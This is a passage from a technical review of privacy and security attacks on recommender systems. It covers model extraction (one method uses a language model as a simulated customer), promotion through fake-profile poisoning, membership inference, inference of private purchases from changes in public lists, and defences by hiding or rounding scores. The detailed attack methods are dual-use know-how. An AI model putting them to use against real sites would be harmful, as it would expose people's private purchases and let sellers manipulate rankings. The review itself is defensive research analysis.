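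The attacker doesn't have to know the target's architecture. Averaged over all targets, a NARM copy had an Agr@10 of 0.597, a SASRec copy 0.548 and a BERT4Rec copy 0.471. Increasing the query budget helped a lot at first and then hardly at all.

### Letting a language model choose the clicks

*LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random choice from each list with a choice by a language model, GPT-4o-mini, acting as a customer. Given the titles of some earlier items and the current recommendations, the model picks what that customer would want next. To keep the prompt short, it includes only the beginning and end of a long history. After a while, the model also writes a summary of the customer's tastes and uses it to guide later choices.

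The researchers had to correct for two biases. When they showed the model 100 unrelated products, 70% of its choices came from the first 30 places, so they shuffled each list before the model saw it. Histories made of recommendations also missed products that the target rarely recommends, so the researchers added enough random sequences to cover an expected 90% of the catalogue. By their formula, that takes about 2.3 random draws per product, or roughly 126,000 for Amazon Beauty.

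They tested the same three architectures on beauty products, Steam and Amazon's video games, again with 5,000 sequences. The averages of their nine results for Agr@10 are:

| Source of the queries | Agr@10 |
|---|---|
| Grown sequences, random choice | 0.565 |
| Language model alone | 0.595 |
| Random sequences | 0.627 |
| Language model plus random sequences | 0.697 |
| The target's real training data, same amount | 0.714 |

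The complete method did best of the four that need no real data, but Zhao, Jing and colleagues credit the language model with more than their results support. The language model alone improved on the older attack by only 0.03 and did worse than random sequences alone. Adding random sequences contributed another 0.10. They don't report a test of the older attack with the same random sequences added, so most of the improvement may have nothing to do with language models.

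Random queries alone beat the complete method for BERT4Rec on beauty products (0.70 against 0.67) and video games (0.56 against 0.51), but did far worse on Steam (0.58 against 0.75). An attacker without inside knowledge would benefit from using some of each.

The last row of the table shows that using real customer histories instead of invented ones made hardly any difference, so better fake customers can't close much of the remaining gap. Either the attacker needs more queries or a better way to learn from the lists, or the lists don't contain enough information.

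The attack is cheap. Copying a NARM recommender for beauty products cost $7.69 in language-model fees when the language model chose five items at a time, and about $38 when it chose one at a time. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did nearly as well as GPT-4o-mini, so a much stronger model might not help much.

Other attackers start with some data. *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) limits both the queries and the target data available to the attacker, and supplements them with data from elsewhere that cover the same items. In Zhao, Jing and colleagues' tests, a few real histories also raised the older attack's average agreement from 0.565 to 0.651, but the complete method stayed at about 0.70.

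### Copying from public pages

All of this assumes that the attacker can submit any history and get a list of 100 items. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses only the short lists that websites show to everyone. An Amazon product page, for example, displays items that other customers also viewed.

The researchers' attacker starts at a random product, records the recommended items in order, moves to one of them (usually one near the front) and repeats. On sites that recommend only to members, such as MovieLens, the attacker opens accounts, rates random films and records the suggestions. The researchers collected lists this way from Amazon, Airbnb, the music service NetEase and MovieLens, at no more than four requests a minute. At four requests a minute, visiting 50,000 product pages takes just under nine days.

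The copy is much simpler than a sequential recommender. It gives each item a vector and places two items close together if one appears on the other's page. For each page, the loss penalizes the copy unless every recommended item is closer to the page's item than a random item is, by some margin. The attacker turns positions into numbers by including the term log(M ÷ r) in the margin, where M is the number of items and r is the recommended item's place. With 10,000 items, this term is 9.2 for first place and 6.9 for tenth.

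The copy's ten nearest items matched 97% of the site's own ten for Airbnb listings in Manhattan, 81% for Airbnb across the United States and 74% for products from all over Amazon. These figures are far higher than the agreement of 0.574 in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but they measure an easier task. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues chose the test items from the pages they had collected, and they don't mention keeping any out of the training data. In Manhattan they collected 5,000 listings and tested 5,000, so the copy had probably been trained on most of the correct answers. That is good enough for an attacker who only cares about those items, but it doesn't show that the copy can predict lists it wasn't trained on.

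They also ran the method on nine known algorithms with public datasets. On MovieLens-1M, it reproduced 82% to 93% of the top ten recommendations, depending on the algorithm.

Because the researchers had those models in their own laboratory, they could also compare the similarity values behind the lists. They calculated how similar each pair of films was according to the target and according to the copy, then correlated the two. For the three algorithms that appear in both tests, the correlations were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.68, although the copies reproduced about 92% or 93% of the top ten. A copy can evidently get the visible list nearly right while matching the underlying similarities only roughly.

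### Inventing the missing scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, try to give the copy numbers to match even though the target returns only a list. They assign the item in place j the value

v(j) = α^(j−1),

with α = 0.97, and turn the values into shares with a softmax at temperature 0.5. Training then pushes the copy's shares towards these invented ones, alongside a list loss of the same form as Yue and colleagues'. The justification comes from psychology: people pay more attention to what they see first.

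The paper illustrates the idea with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three items, but its actual settings produce much more even weights. For Ana's list of P, Q and R, the formula gives 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. On a list of 100, the first item gets about 3.3% of the total weight and the last about 0.5%.

These values depend only on position, so they add no information to the ranked list and cannot recover the target's scores. The two recommenders in the earlier example both rank Ana's films P, Q, R, S, T, but the first has P and Q nearly tied and the second has P far ahead. Applying the same softmax to the real scores of the top three would give 0.39, 0.38 and 0.23 for the first recommender and 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18 for the second. The invented shares are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31 for both.

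They could still help training, for instance by making the copy take more care over the top of the list. Zhang, Li and colleagues report better agreement than two earlier methods in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture. These are the averages for each dataset:

| Agr@10 | Yue and colleagues' method | ME-MIA | Invented values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Steam | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
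| Amazon Beauty | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

ME-MIA, another list-based method, comes from work on membership inference. Overall, agreement averaged 0.574 for the oldest method, 0.595 for ME-MIA and 0.627 for the method using invented values. The gain in Agr@1 was similar, with scores of 0.506, 0.501 and 0.553 in the same order.

I would trust the comparison with ME-MIA more.

Four of the nine results listed for the oldest method are identical to those Yue and colleagues published in 2021, even though the target models' accuracy differs between the two papers, so they aren't the same models. A fifth result, agreement for BERT4Rec on Steam, differs by one digit, appearing as 0.607 instead of 0.667. This may be a copying error, which would halve the new method's lead there.

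The choice of α matters a good deal. With NARM on MovieLens, reducing α from 0.97 to 0.7 would lower Agr@10 from 0.757 to about 0.69, below the 0.747 listed for the older method, which uses no invented values. Zhang, Li and colleagues take the success of high values of α as support for their psychological theory. But a high α makes the invented values fall slowly down the ranking, so its success looks more like evidence that strongly emphasizing the first few places does harm.

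They never compare the invented values, or the scores that the trained copy produces, with the target's real scores, though they could easily have done so because they trained the targets themselves. The copy's scores might well be closer to the real scores than the invented values are, since many overlapping lists constrain them. The correlations in *Reverse Attack* come closest to such a comparison, and they suggest that the real scores can be partly recovered.

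### Would real scores make a better copy?

None of these attacks copies the same recommender separately from scores and from lists, using the same number of queries for each. Engineers who compress their own models have come closer to making that comparison.

*RD-Suite* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight ways of distilling a ranking model, mostly for search engines. In the main test, a large teacher scored 50 candidate documents for each search query, and a smaller student learned from these scores and from human labels. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank on two standard sets of search queries, one per column. It is 100 if the right document always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

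| What the student learned from | MS MARCO | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 40.0 | 52.7 |
| Labels and the teacher's order | 42.0 | 58.5 |
| Labels and scores, squared error | 42.1 | 58.5 |
| Labels and scores, softmax | 42.4 | 59.1 |
| The teacher itself | 43.6 | 60.1 |

The order alone provided 82% of the best score method's improvement on MS MARCO and 91% on NQ. In another test, the student learned only from the teacher, without labels, which is closer to an attacker's position. It reached 43.8 with softmax, 43.4 with the order alone and 43.2 with squared error. Qin and colleagues emphasise that score values help, and the methods that used them ranked higher on average. But the advantage is small, and an unsuitable loss can eliminate it.

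Scores in the wrong form can be less useful to an attacker than the order alone. When Qin and colleagues passed the teacher's scores through a softmax before applying squared error, the result on NQ fell from 58.5 to 54.9, well below the result from the order alone. Amazon Personalize also returns scores that have been through a softmax. An attacker could undo most of the damage by taking logarithms of the scores, but one who put them unchanged into a standard loss might do better using only the order.

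The order in this experiment covered all 50 candidates, so it resembles a full ranking more than a top-k list. A method that used only the teacher's top one, five or ten documents, and treated them as equally good, scored 40.3 on MS MARCO and 57.1 on NQ. The drop suggests that losing the lower part of the ranking may hurt a copier more than losing the scores, although this method differs from the others in more than list length.

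*Rejuvenating Cross-Entropy Loss in Knowledge Distillation for Recommender Systems* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) compares methods on data about scientific articles, places people visited and local businesses. CD, which matches the teacher's predictions item by item, had an average Recall@10 of 0.0584 over 15 combinations of data and models. RRD, the list method based on a series of draws, averaged 0.0591 and did better in 12 of the 15. This gives no sign that a student model needs the teacher's scores, but it isn't a clean test of scores against order because the methods also choose their training items differently.

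Matching the scores of only the teacher's top items did surprisingly badly, often worse than every established method. Ana's films illustrate Zhu and Zhang's explanation. Suppose the copy gives P, Q and R exactly the right scores but scores U far above all three. A loss computed only on P, Q and R is zero, so training does not lower U's score. The loss also has to include the items that the copy wrongly ranks high.

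The paper's method does this, and it improved Recall@10 by 3% to 11% over the best competitor. But it needs the teacher's scores for items that the student selects, many of which are outside the teacher's top list. An attacker who gets scores only for the top k can't obtain those. The method works unchanged if the attacker can get a score for any chosen item, as Amazon's call for ranking a caller-supplied list allows.

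So exact scores for the top ten or twenty items may add little to an attacker's copy, while the ability to request a score for any item could add quite a lot. Companies do value scores when they distil their own systems. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), on an industrial recommender, notes that continuous scores preserve how strongly the teacher prefers an item. The compression studies also measure how well the student predicts what people want, which can hide large differences in how faithfully it imitates the teacher, as the random sequences showed. They all train the student gradually, whereas an attacker with exact scores from a simple enough model could solve for the item vectors directly.

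### From the copy back to the target

To promote an item, an attacker needs a copy that reacts to manipulation in the same way as the target, even if it is otherwise imperfect. Yue and colleagues tested this by adding items to real users' histories. The attacker uses the copy's gradients to find ten promising items, tries each one on the copy and keeps the one that gives the promoted item the highest score, which the target would never have revealed.

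They measured success with NDCG@10, which for a single item is 1 ÷ log₂(1 + rank) inside the top ten and zero outside it. First place scores 1 and third place scores 0.5. On Steam, two added games raised the average for pushed items from 0.070 to 0.381. The method also beat a reinforcement-learning attack that used the pushed item's rank as its reward, so using rank feedback to build a copy seems to work better than learning from it by trial and error.

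For NARM, an attack planned on the copy was 94.8% as effective as one planned on the target itself on MovieLens, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on beauty products. Agreement between the copy and the target doesn't predict this very well. The copies for MovieLens and Steam had nearly the same Agr@10 (0.747 and 0.722), yet the attack transferred much better on MovieLens. One possible reason is that the attacker added ten items to each history on MovieLens and only two on Steam.

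Obscure items were harder to promote. For the least popular fifth of items, the attack on NARM raised NDCG@10 from 0.005 to 0.701 on MovieLens, but only from 0.000 to 0.017 on Steam, and it had no effect on beauty products. The attacker also needs a way to write to other people's histories, such as malware on their devices, so most dishonest sellers could not carry out this attack.

Fake accounts are more practical. Yue and colleagues' attacker fills their profiles by alternating the pushed item with items that the copy rates as unlikely to go with it. When the target is retrained on these profiles, it learns to recommend the pushed item after almost anything. With fake users equal to 1% of real ones, the average NDCG@10 on beauty products rose from 0.066 to 0.240. Planning the profiles on the copy worked about as well as planning them on the target, even though the copies of the beauty recommenders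 were poor. Yue and colleagues suspect the method for generating profiles limits this attack more than the quality of the copy does.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared their poisoning attack, planned on the copy, with older attacks that rely on knowing the target's algorithm and data. For ethical reasons, they tested only on stored datasets. Across three matrix factorisation models and two datasets, with fake users equal to 5% of real ones, their attack filled 25% to 45% of top-ten places with pushed items, or 75% to 94% of what the best older attack achieved. With 1% fake users, it achieved 46% to 85% of the best older attack's result. Inside knowledge seems to matter most when the attacker controls few accounts.

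A somewhat better copy doesn't make these attacks much stronger. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens, the values that Zhang, Li and colleagues invented raised the copy's Agr@10 from 0.58 to 0.63, but the success rate of attacks on users' histories rose only from 0.817 to 0.837.

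## Inferring who is in the training data

Membership inference began with classifiers, such as networks that label photos. Training adjusts the network to give each training photo's correct label a high probability, usually higher than it gives the correct label of a new photo. For example, it might give the correct label 0.99 for a photo it trained on and 0.85 for a similar new photo. An attacker who sees these probabilities can choose a cut-off, say 0.95, and guess that the photos above it were in the training data.

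To choose a good cut-off, the attacker can train a *shadow model* on their own data. They know which examples went into it, so they can see how its outputs differ between those examples and new ones. This difference has to be similar in the target, but the shadow model doesn't have to learn from the target's answers, as a surrogate model does.

A classifier that hides its probabilities can still be vulnerable to membership inference. *Debiasing Learning for Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2022) cites successful attacks that need only the predicted label. Some of these alter an input until the label changes, because training examples tend to withstand more alteration. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) consider such methods impractical against real recommenders and instead look at how well a person's recommendations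 fit that person's history.

### From a history and a list to a guess

Zhang, Ren and colleagues define a recommender's *members* as the people whose data it was trained on. Their attacker can use a person's history and ranked recommendations, but no scores, to decide whether that person is a member.

The attacker first needs a vector for each item. The target's vectors are hidden, so the attacker factorises a separate table of ratings that covers the same items. This also produces user vectors, but the attacker discards them because the table may not include the people under attack.

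The attacker then averages the vectors of the items in the person's history, averages the vectors of the recommended items, and subtracts:

gap = average of history − average of recommendations.

Suppose the attacker's vectors match those in the earlier film example. Ana's history averages (0.8, 0.2) and her recommendations P, Q and R average (0.73, 0.40), so the gap is (0.07, −0.20). If the recommender had no data on Ana, it might show her the three most popular films. If these were R, S and T, their average would be (0.30, 0.73) and the gap would be (0.50, −0.53), which is much larger.

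To learn which gaps indicate membership, the attacker trains a shadow recommender on some of the people in another dataset. The shadow recommender gives those people personal recommendations and gives everyone else the most popular items. The attacker calculates each person's gap, labels it "member" or "non-member", and trains a small neural network, with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units, to predict the label from the gap. The attacker can then apply this network to people who use the target recommender.

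Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens-1M and two music datasets, from Last.fm and Amazon. The target recommenders used one of three methods: item-based filtering, which recommends items similar to those a person has chosen; a latent factor model, which is a form of matrix factorisation; or neural collaborative filtering (NCF). All users had at least 20 interactions, and each recommendation list contained 100 items.

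The table shows average AUCs for shadow recommenders trained on data similar to the target's. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher membership score than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Shadow uses the same algorithm | Shadow uses a different algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Last.fm | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.90 | 0.67 |

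Some attacks failed completely, which the averages don't show. On Amazon's data, an NCF shadow gave an AUC of 0.51 against item-based filtering and 0.49 against the latent factor model. But matching the target's algorithm wasn't always best. On the same data, an item-based shadow attacked the latent factor model better than another latent factor model did (0.89 versus 0.78). A real attacker would have trouble choosing between shadows, because they couldn't learn from the target whether a guess was right.

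The attack also got weaker when the attacker had less data. Cutting the shadow dataset to 70% of its size reduced AUC from 0.78 to 0.63 against the latent factor model on Last.fm. Cutting the recommendation list from 100 films to 20 reduced AUC from 0.998 to 0.764 against item-based filtering on MovieLens. Lengthening lists beyond about 50 items made little difference.

The order of the list in rank feedback also helps this attack, giving it information that an unordered set would not provide. Zhang, Ren and colleagues tried a weighted average in which the first of 100 recommendations counted 100 times as much as the last, and it worked better than an unweighted average.

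### Comparing with an empty account

Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, dispense with the shadow recommender and the neural network. Their attacker opens a new account, does nothing with it and records its recommendations, which should be generally popular items. The attacker still needs item vectors from outside data, and uses them to calculate two distances:

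α₁ = distance between the person's average recommendation and the average popular item

α₂ = distance between the person's average recommendation and the average item in their history.

If α₁ is larger than α₂, the recommendations are closer to the person's history than to the popular items, and the attacker guesses "member".

Ana's recommendations average (0.73, 0.40). If the empty account gets R, S and T, α₁ is 0.55 and α₂ is 0.21, so the attacker correctly guesses that she is a member. If Ana also got R, S and T, α₁ would be 0 and α₂ would be 0.73, so the attacker would guess that she is not a member. The attacker compares each person's two distances with each other, so there is no need to choose a cut-off.

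Chi and colleagues tested five recommenders on three datasets, with these average results:

| Dataset | Members identified | Non-members wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 85% | 3.3% | 91% |
| Ta-feng (groceries) | 76% | 0% | 89% |
| Amazon Beauty | 51% | 0% | 76% |

The attack took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 129 seconds for Zhang, Ren and colleagues' method. It also avoided that method's problems with mismatched shadows. When the shadow used a different dataset and algorithm from the target, the older attack flagged at least 99% of non-members as members in eight of the ten MovieLens tests. Chi and colleagues say their attack was the most accurate in every MovieLens setting, but their table shows an exception for BERT4Rec. The attack from *Debiasing Learning*, which tries to correct for differences between shadow and target, had an accuracy of 0.868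 there, compared with 0.808 for theirs.

Short lists did not weaken the new attack in the one case Chi and colleagues report. Against GRU4Rec, a sequential recommender, on MovieLens, the attack's accuracy fell slightly as the list grew from 10 films to 100, but stayed above 97.5%. They suggest that the drop may occur because longer lists add popular items to members' recommendations.

### Membership or personalisation?

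Both attacks assume that members get personal recommendations and non-members get popular items. The researchers also built their experiments this way, so the results mainly show how well the attacks distinguish a personal list from a popular one.

This explains the zeros in the table. If a non-member gets exactly the same list as the empty account, α₁ is zero and the attack cannot flag that person. The lists must have differed slightly on MovieLens, perhaps because the recommender removed films that people had already seen.

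A member with popular tastes can look like a non-member. Suppose Dan's history averages (0.3, 0.8). The crude recommender shows him T, S and Q, which average (0.40, 0.73). That average is closer to the popular average (0.10 away) than to his history (0.12 away), so Chi and colleagues' test wrongly classifies him as a non-member.

The test is likely to make the opposite mistake with a sequential recommender, which takes the person's history as input. A model that has never trained on Ana can still recommend P, Q and R once it receives the two films she has watched, and the test will classify her as a member. Three of the five recommenders that Chi and colleagues tested are sequential, but the experiments still gave non-members popular items. He and colleagues, in their survey, reasonably describe the assumption that non-members receive popular items as brittle.

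An experiment by Zhang, Ren and colleagues supports the objection. Their defence gave non-members a random selection from a larger pool of popular items and left members' lists unchanged. The attack's AUC fell to 0.50–0.51 against the latent factor model on all three datasets, but was still 0.81 against item-based filtering on Amazon's music data. Against the latent factor model, at least, the attack seems to have depended on non-members all getting nearly the same list.

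According to the survey, ME-MIA, the list-based copying method mentioned earlier, is meant for sequential recommenders that personalise for every user. It infers membership from the copy's scores, ranks and item similarities, so the attacker can use scores while needing only lists from the target. The version that starts without any real user data is less effective.

It is also unclear who would carry out these attacks on a live site. Anyone who can see Ana's personal list is probably using her account or device, and already knows she uses the site. Nearly everyone with a long history is probably in the training data anyway. More plausibly, people could use the attacks to check whether a site has used their data, as Zhang, Ren and colleagues suggest. But if Ana had opted out of training, a sequential recommender could make her think the site had ignored her request.

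### Inferring a single interaction

*User-level* inference tells an attacker whether a shop trained on Ana's data, which may reveal only that she is a customer. *Interaction-level* inference can be far more serious, because it could reveal that the data include her purchase of an HIV treatment.

The survey distinguishes interaction-level membership, which is whether a particular interaction record is in the training data, from whether the user likes the item and whether she has interacted with it. Ana might like a film without having watched it, and she might have watched it without the record being in the training data. An attack has to detect the effect of that one record among all her others. The gap between her average history and average recommendations is too coarse a measure to do this.

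The attacker often can't just look for the film in Ana's list either, because many recommenders leave out items that a person has already bought or watched. MINER, an attack that the survey describes, therefore measures how close the film is to the films that do appear. For each recommended item, it calculates

distance between the two items ÷ log₂(rank + 1).

Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the training data include Ana's viewing of the film at (0.9, 0.1). The film's distances from P, Q and R are 0.10, 0.41 and 0.57. Dividing these by the logarithms gives 0.10, 0.26 and 0.28. MINER calculates several kinds of distance and trains a classifier on the results. It uses only rank feedback, but it was designed for recommenders that draw on a knowledge graph.

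RecLiRA uses scores. It comes from He, Gu and Chen (2025), in *RecPS*, which proposes a way for companies to measure the privacy risk of each interaction in their data. It adapts an attack on classifiers to recommenders that predict the probability p of an interaction. The company trains about 500 shadow models, each on a random half of the interactions. It then calculates

q = |2p − 1| and φ = ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

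and compares φ with its usual values for interactions that a model did not train on. Suppose those values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model gives Ana's film a probability of 0.95, q is 0.90 and φ is 2.20, which is higher than 98.6% of them. A probability of 0.70 gives a φ of −0.41, higher than only 34%. The film with a probability of 0.95 is therefore much more likely to be in the training data.

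The formula gives the same φ for a probability of 0.05 as for 0.95. A film that the model confidently predicts Ana would dislike therefore looks as much like training data as one it confidently predicts she would choose. An attacker who also used the direction of the prediction might do better.

RecLiRA had an AUC above 0.9 in all six tests, on two recommenders and three datasets, and about 0.99 on the Amazon music and beauty data. MINER did much worse, but this doesn't show how much scores help an attacker, because the two attacks differ in almost every other respect too. He, Gu and Chen also had to modify MINER because neither recommender used a knowledge graph, and they evaluated RecLiRA with shadow models that had the same architecture and training method as the target.

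| Attack | What it infers | What it reads from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ren and colleagues | Whether a person is a member | Ranked list |
| Chi and colleagues | Whether a person is a member | Recommended items, including an empty account's |
| ME-MIA | Whether a person is a member | Ranked lists, used to build a copy with scores |
| MINER | Whether one interaction was in the training data | Ranked list |
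| RecLiRA | Whether one interaction was in the training data | Predicted probability |

Nobody seems to have run the same membership attack on one recommender both with scores and with only the ranking. The survey calls the role of item scores in these attacks underexplored. It also classes access to predicted probabilities as white-box, although Google describes its retail service's scores as probabilities and returns them in response to ordinary requests. RecLiRA doesn't apply to matrix factorisation models whose scores can't be read as the probability of an interaction. It would probably also need changes to work with Amazon Personalize, whose scores are shares of a total.

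Tastes and popularity can mislead an interaction-level attack too. Ana's film might get a high probability because people with similar tastes enjoy it, even if the model was never trained on her viewing of it. The survey recommends comparing a recommender's behaviour with and without the interaction in its training data.

The risk measure in *RecPS* comes close to this. For each interaction, it compares how often the attack flags shadow models trained on that interaction with how often it flags shadow models trained without it. Ana's tastes and the film's popularity are the same for both groups of models. Based on users' average scores, the attack was roughly 60 to 140 times as likely to flag an interaction when it was in the training data. These figures overstate the attack's success, because the method chooses the most favourable cut-off for each interaction and then measures success on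 the same models. An outsider facing one target could not make this comparison, and would be more likely to mistake a popular film for training data.

A company can use the measure to decide which data to delete. On Amazon's music data, removing all the interactions of the riskiest 5% of users reduced an NCF recommender's hit ratio for 100-item lists by 37%. Removing only the riskiest 70% of their interactions reduced it by 16% and still brought all of those users below the original cut-off for the riskiest 5%. Removing the riskiest users also slightly raised the measured risk for about 10% to 20% of those who remained.

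### Private data in a language model's prompt

The operator of a recommender built on a language model may put some customers' histories in the prompt as examples of how to make recommendations for others. If Ana's history is one of them, an attacker may be able to infer this from the answers, even if the model wasn't trained on it.

He, Fang and colleagues (2025) introduce two attacks of this kind in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*. ItemMem exploits the model's memory of items in the prompt, and RecInertia exploits its tendency to stick to earlier recommendations. Both attacks rely on differences in the model's recommendations, so they can work without the model copying out its prompt. Defences against prompt extraction did not easily stop them.

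The survey also describes an attack on the training data of recommenders built on language models. The attack uses a smaller reference model to avoid the compute needed to train large shadow models, and it combines the recommender's confidence, its loss and the contents of its hidden layers. This requires much more access than a list of recommendations provides.

With these systems, the question "Was Ana's data used?" can be ambiguous, because her purchases might be in the training data, a stored memory, a database that the model searches, or the current prompt. Removing them from the prompt could protect her in the next conversation without changing what the model learned in training.

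### Watching public lists change

The attacks above rely on observations of a recommender at one point in time. In *You Might Also Like*, Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011) instead tracked how public recommendations changed over time. They needed no fake accounts or access to the target's personal list.

Suppose an attacker knows 20 obscure books that Ana owns, perhaps because she has reviewed them. Each book has a public list of related books. When Ana adds another book to her collection, it becomes slightly more related to all 20. If that book appears or rises on many of their lists at about the same time, the attacker can guess that Ana has added it. Obscure books work best because one reader has more effect on their lists and few other people own the same combination.

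Calandrino and colleagues tried this on four sites:

| Site | What the attacker could see | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch | Covariances between all pairs of answers to personal questions | A third of volunteers' secret answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing | Ordered lists of 10 to 30 books | 6 guesses per user at 90% accuracy, or 58 at 50% |
| Last.fm | Ordered lists of up to 250 tracks, with match scores | For one user, 27 correct guesses at 51% accuracy, or 557 at 21% |
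| Amazon | Ordered lists of 10 products, plus sales ranks | Accuracy unknown, but later reviews supported three examples |

A covariance measures how often two answers occur together compared with what chance would predict. Like a score, it can reveal changes too small to alter a ranking. This should help an attacker, but the results don't show by how much. Of the two sites that supplied numerical strengths, Hunch was easy to attack and Last.fm was difficult.

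Other differences between the sites could easily explain this. The attacker on Hunch chose which questions the person would answer and knew when to look for changes. Last.fm combined each person's listening with that of over 30 million monthly users. It updated its lists only once during the six-month experiment, after about four months, and had also changed its algorithm. Last.fm also rescaled each list's match scores so that the highest was 1, which made them harder to compare. The attack mainly tracked positions and used the match scores only to check how closely the user's known tracks were related to each other.

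On Amazon, sales ranks were another clue. In one example, a gay-themed film appeared in the related-item lists of five products that a customer had reviewed, and its sales rank improved from just under 50,000 to under 20,000 at about the same time. The researchers inferred that the customer had bought the film, and he reviewed it within a month. They checked only purchases that customers later chose to review, so the example doesn't show how often the method would expose something a person wanted to hide.

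They also simulated a film site using Netflix ratings from 10,000 people. The site published 50 related films for each film, with raw similarity scores, and updated them every day. The attacker knew half of each target's ratings. At 90% accuracy, the attack inferred 4.5% of the ratings that sufficiently active users made in one month, and at 80% accuracy it inferred 7.5%. They don't report a version without the scores, which would have directly tested how much the scores helped the attack.

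Calandrino and colleagues describe another attack that doesn't need scores, though they did not test it. It works on a recommender that finds the k people most similar to a user and recommends what they have bought. The attacker creates k fake accounts and gives each one the purchases they already know Ana has made. About eight known purchases would be enough on a site with hundreds of thousands of users. Each fake account's nearest neighbours are then the other k − 1 fakes and Ana, so any new item the site recommends must come from her history, even if the recommendations are unordered.

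Shared tastes are less of a problem for attacks that track how lists change. In a test with eight simulated Hunch users, the attack answered 74% of the secret questions correctly, compared with 34% for a predictor that guessed the most likely answers from the same statistics. In the Netflix simulation, more than half of the films the attack inferred were outside a standard predictor's top 1,000 guesses for that person. The attack was evidently detecting real activity, not just guessing what someone with those tastes would choose.

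The attacker could still attribute the activity to the wrong person. Many public libraries have LibraryThing accounts with thousands of books, and a library may own every book the attacker associates with Ana. If the library adds a new title, the related-book lists change as they would if Ana had added it.

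## Hiding or rounding scores

A company can sort items by their exact scores, then leave the scores out of its responses or round them until small changes no longer show. Both defences are easy to adopt because neither changes the model or the recommendations.

### Leaving the scores out

Hiding scores helps most against exact recovery of the item vectors. To find Cleo's missing scores, an attacker has to solve equations such as 0.76a + 0.30b = 0.68, which can't be set up without seeing some scores. Rankings can only partly replace those scores.

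Hiding scores can fail if the interface gives an attacker another way to measure them. Carlini and colleagues, for example, recovered a language model's hidden logits by adjusting the bias on its tokens. Their simplest method is a binary search, in which the attacker tries a bias in the middle of the possible range, sees which token the model outputs, discards half the range and repeats. This took 10 queries per logit and gave about 7 bits of precision. They also calculated the minimum number of queries for any such method. A reply that picks one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8 bits, so an attacker needs at least 1.5 queries per logit for 6 bits of precision and 3.6 for 23 bits. A recommender with a slider for "more comedies" would be open to a similar attack if the slider added a fixed amount to every comedy's score.

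Cohen and colleagues' results showed that hiding scores gives almost no protection against photo attacks if the full ranking stays visible. It gives no protection against attacks that tune fake profiles, because those attacks use only the number of observer accounts that see the pushed item.

Hiding scores also doesn't prevent copying, because an attacker can train a copy on the order alone. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* that the usual defences for classifiers alter the output probabilities, which doesn't help when the output is a top-k list. Hiding scores would still stop an attacker from requesting a score for any chosen item, which is valuable for copying. A company that offers such a call should restrict it before dealing with the scores of the top ten.

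The effect on membership inference depends on the attack. RecLiRA needs the predicted probability, so it stops working. Attacks that compare a person's history with their recommendations are unaffected, and ME-MIA can calculate approximate scores from a copy of the recommender. The review by He and colleagues covers many defences against membership inference in recommenders, but not hiding or rounding scores, perhaps because most of the attacks assume that the scores are already hidden.

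### The arithmetic of rounding

Suppose a product's score for a mock user is 3.47. The attacker tries the two probes from the earlier photo example, which raise the score by 0.002 and 0.020. The catalogue again has one competing item for every 0.0005 of score.

| Photo | Exact score | Two decimals | One decimal | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.470 | 3.47 | 3.5 | – |
| Probe A | 3.472 | 3.47 | 3.5 | 4 |
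| Probe B | 3.490 | 3.49 | 3.5 | 40 |

If the site rounds scores to one decimal, all three photos show 3.5. The attacker's equations become 0.01a + 0.02b = 0 and 0.03a − 0.01b = 0. The only solution is a = b = 0, which doesn't tell the attacker how to change the photo. But if the site also shows the full ranking, the gains of 4 and 40 places still give the attacker exactly the right direction.

When scores are rounded to two decimals, probe A appears to have no effect, but probe B still shows its full gain. The attacker's solution is then (0.57, −0.29) instead of (0.6, −0.2). Its direction is off by about 8 degrees, but the attacker would still darken the example pixel.

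How much protection rounding gives therefore depends on the finest signal still visible. If the scores in the clothing catalogue follow the normal distribution assumed earlier, about 18,000 products in the middle share the same one-decimal score, and a full ranking puts all of them in order. Around place 20, only about eight products share a one-decimal score, and each two-decimal score belongs to about one product. Two-decimal scores are roughly as fine as ranks there, and a third decimal would give the attacker more information than the ranks do. Rounding is therefore most useful on sites that show only short lists.

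Rounding scores to one decimal also makes the recovered vectors less accurate. In the earlier table, Ana's scores for P and Q become 0.8 and 0.7, Ben's become 0.3 and 0.5, and Cleo's become 0.7 and 0.8. The attacker finds a = 0.58 and b = 0.79 instead of 0.5 and 1. Cleo's predicted scores for R, S and T are 0.61, 0.63 and 0.65, while the true ones are 0.65, 0.74 and 0.69, so the attacker wrongly concludes that she prefers T to S. The attacker would reduce the error by collecting more scores than the minimum and fitting them all together, since rounding errors partly cancel.

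Rounding scores to one decimal would hide differences between probabilities close to 1, which matter most for RecLiRA because its formula magnifies them. For example, 0.96 gives a φ of 2.4 and 0.999 gives 6.2, but both probabilities would appear as 1.0. Rounding to whole percentages would still distinguish them.

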